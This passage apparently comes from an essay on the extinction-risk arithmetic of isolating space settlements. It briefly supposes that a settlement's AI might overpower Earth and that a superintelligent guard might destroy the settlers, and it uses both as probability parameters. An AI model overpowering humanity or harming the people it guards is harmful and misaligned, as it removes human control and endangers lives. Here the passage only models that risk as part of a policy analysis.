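With $a$ at 10%, the settlement's own chance of survival falls to 67.3%. If its AI could never reach Earth, the risk of extinction would be 7.5%, still below the 9.6% for a connected settlement. But if the AI's chance of overpowering Earth, $b$, were 50%, the risk would be 12%. Isolation would do more harm than good if $b$ were above about 24%. A 24% chance seems very high for the AI of a small town, but not for that of a large industrial society that had developed in secret for centuries.

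The same numbers can be used to assess Rendall's guard. Suppose a superintelligence stopped every leak, reducing the 0.3 to zero. The settlement's overall chance of survival would rise only from 74.8% to 76%, so the settlers would be better off with the guard only if its chance of destroying them was below about 1.6%. For humanity, a perfect guard would lower the extinction risk from 7.2% to 6%. It would be worth having if its chance of destroying the settlement was below about 30%, provided it could never threaten Earth.

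### The settlers' interest and humanity's

In a town of 10,000, the fall in survival odds from 85.9% to 74.8% amounts to about 1,100 more expected deaths. Isolation wouldn't make people on Earth any safer, because it helps humanity only if they have already died. It would mainly benefit future generations who would otherwise never exist. Settlers who cared mostly about their own children would keep the links, while a founder who wanted to guard against human extinction might cut them. Founders who did so should not tell recruits that isolation was for their own protection.

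Even the benefit to humanity depends on the settlement's risk of failing in later centuries. Ord points out that lasting survival requires the risk to keep falling by some constant fraction each century. If an isolated settlement outlived Earth but still had a 20% chance of failing every century, it would have an 11% chance of lasting another 1,000 years. If the risk were instead 10% in the next century and halved every century after that, the settlement would have about an 81% chance of lasting indefinitely, leaving aside later attacks.

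Survival is also a crude measure of success, since the calculation would count a cruel dictatorship that lasted for centuries as a good outcome. Rendall warns that spreading into space could turn out badly overall if most settlements became dystopias, even if a few did very well.

The conflict of interest would be smaller if only volunteers isolated themselves. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 settlers founded a separate, silent town and the rest stayed connected. The smaller town would have fewer specialists, so assume a 40% chance of local failure. By the figures in the table, it would still lower the extinction risk to about 7.9%. The expected loss would be about 300 lives instead of 1,100, all of them volunteers or their children.
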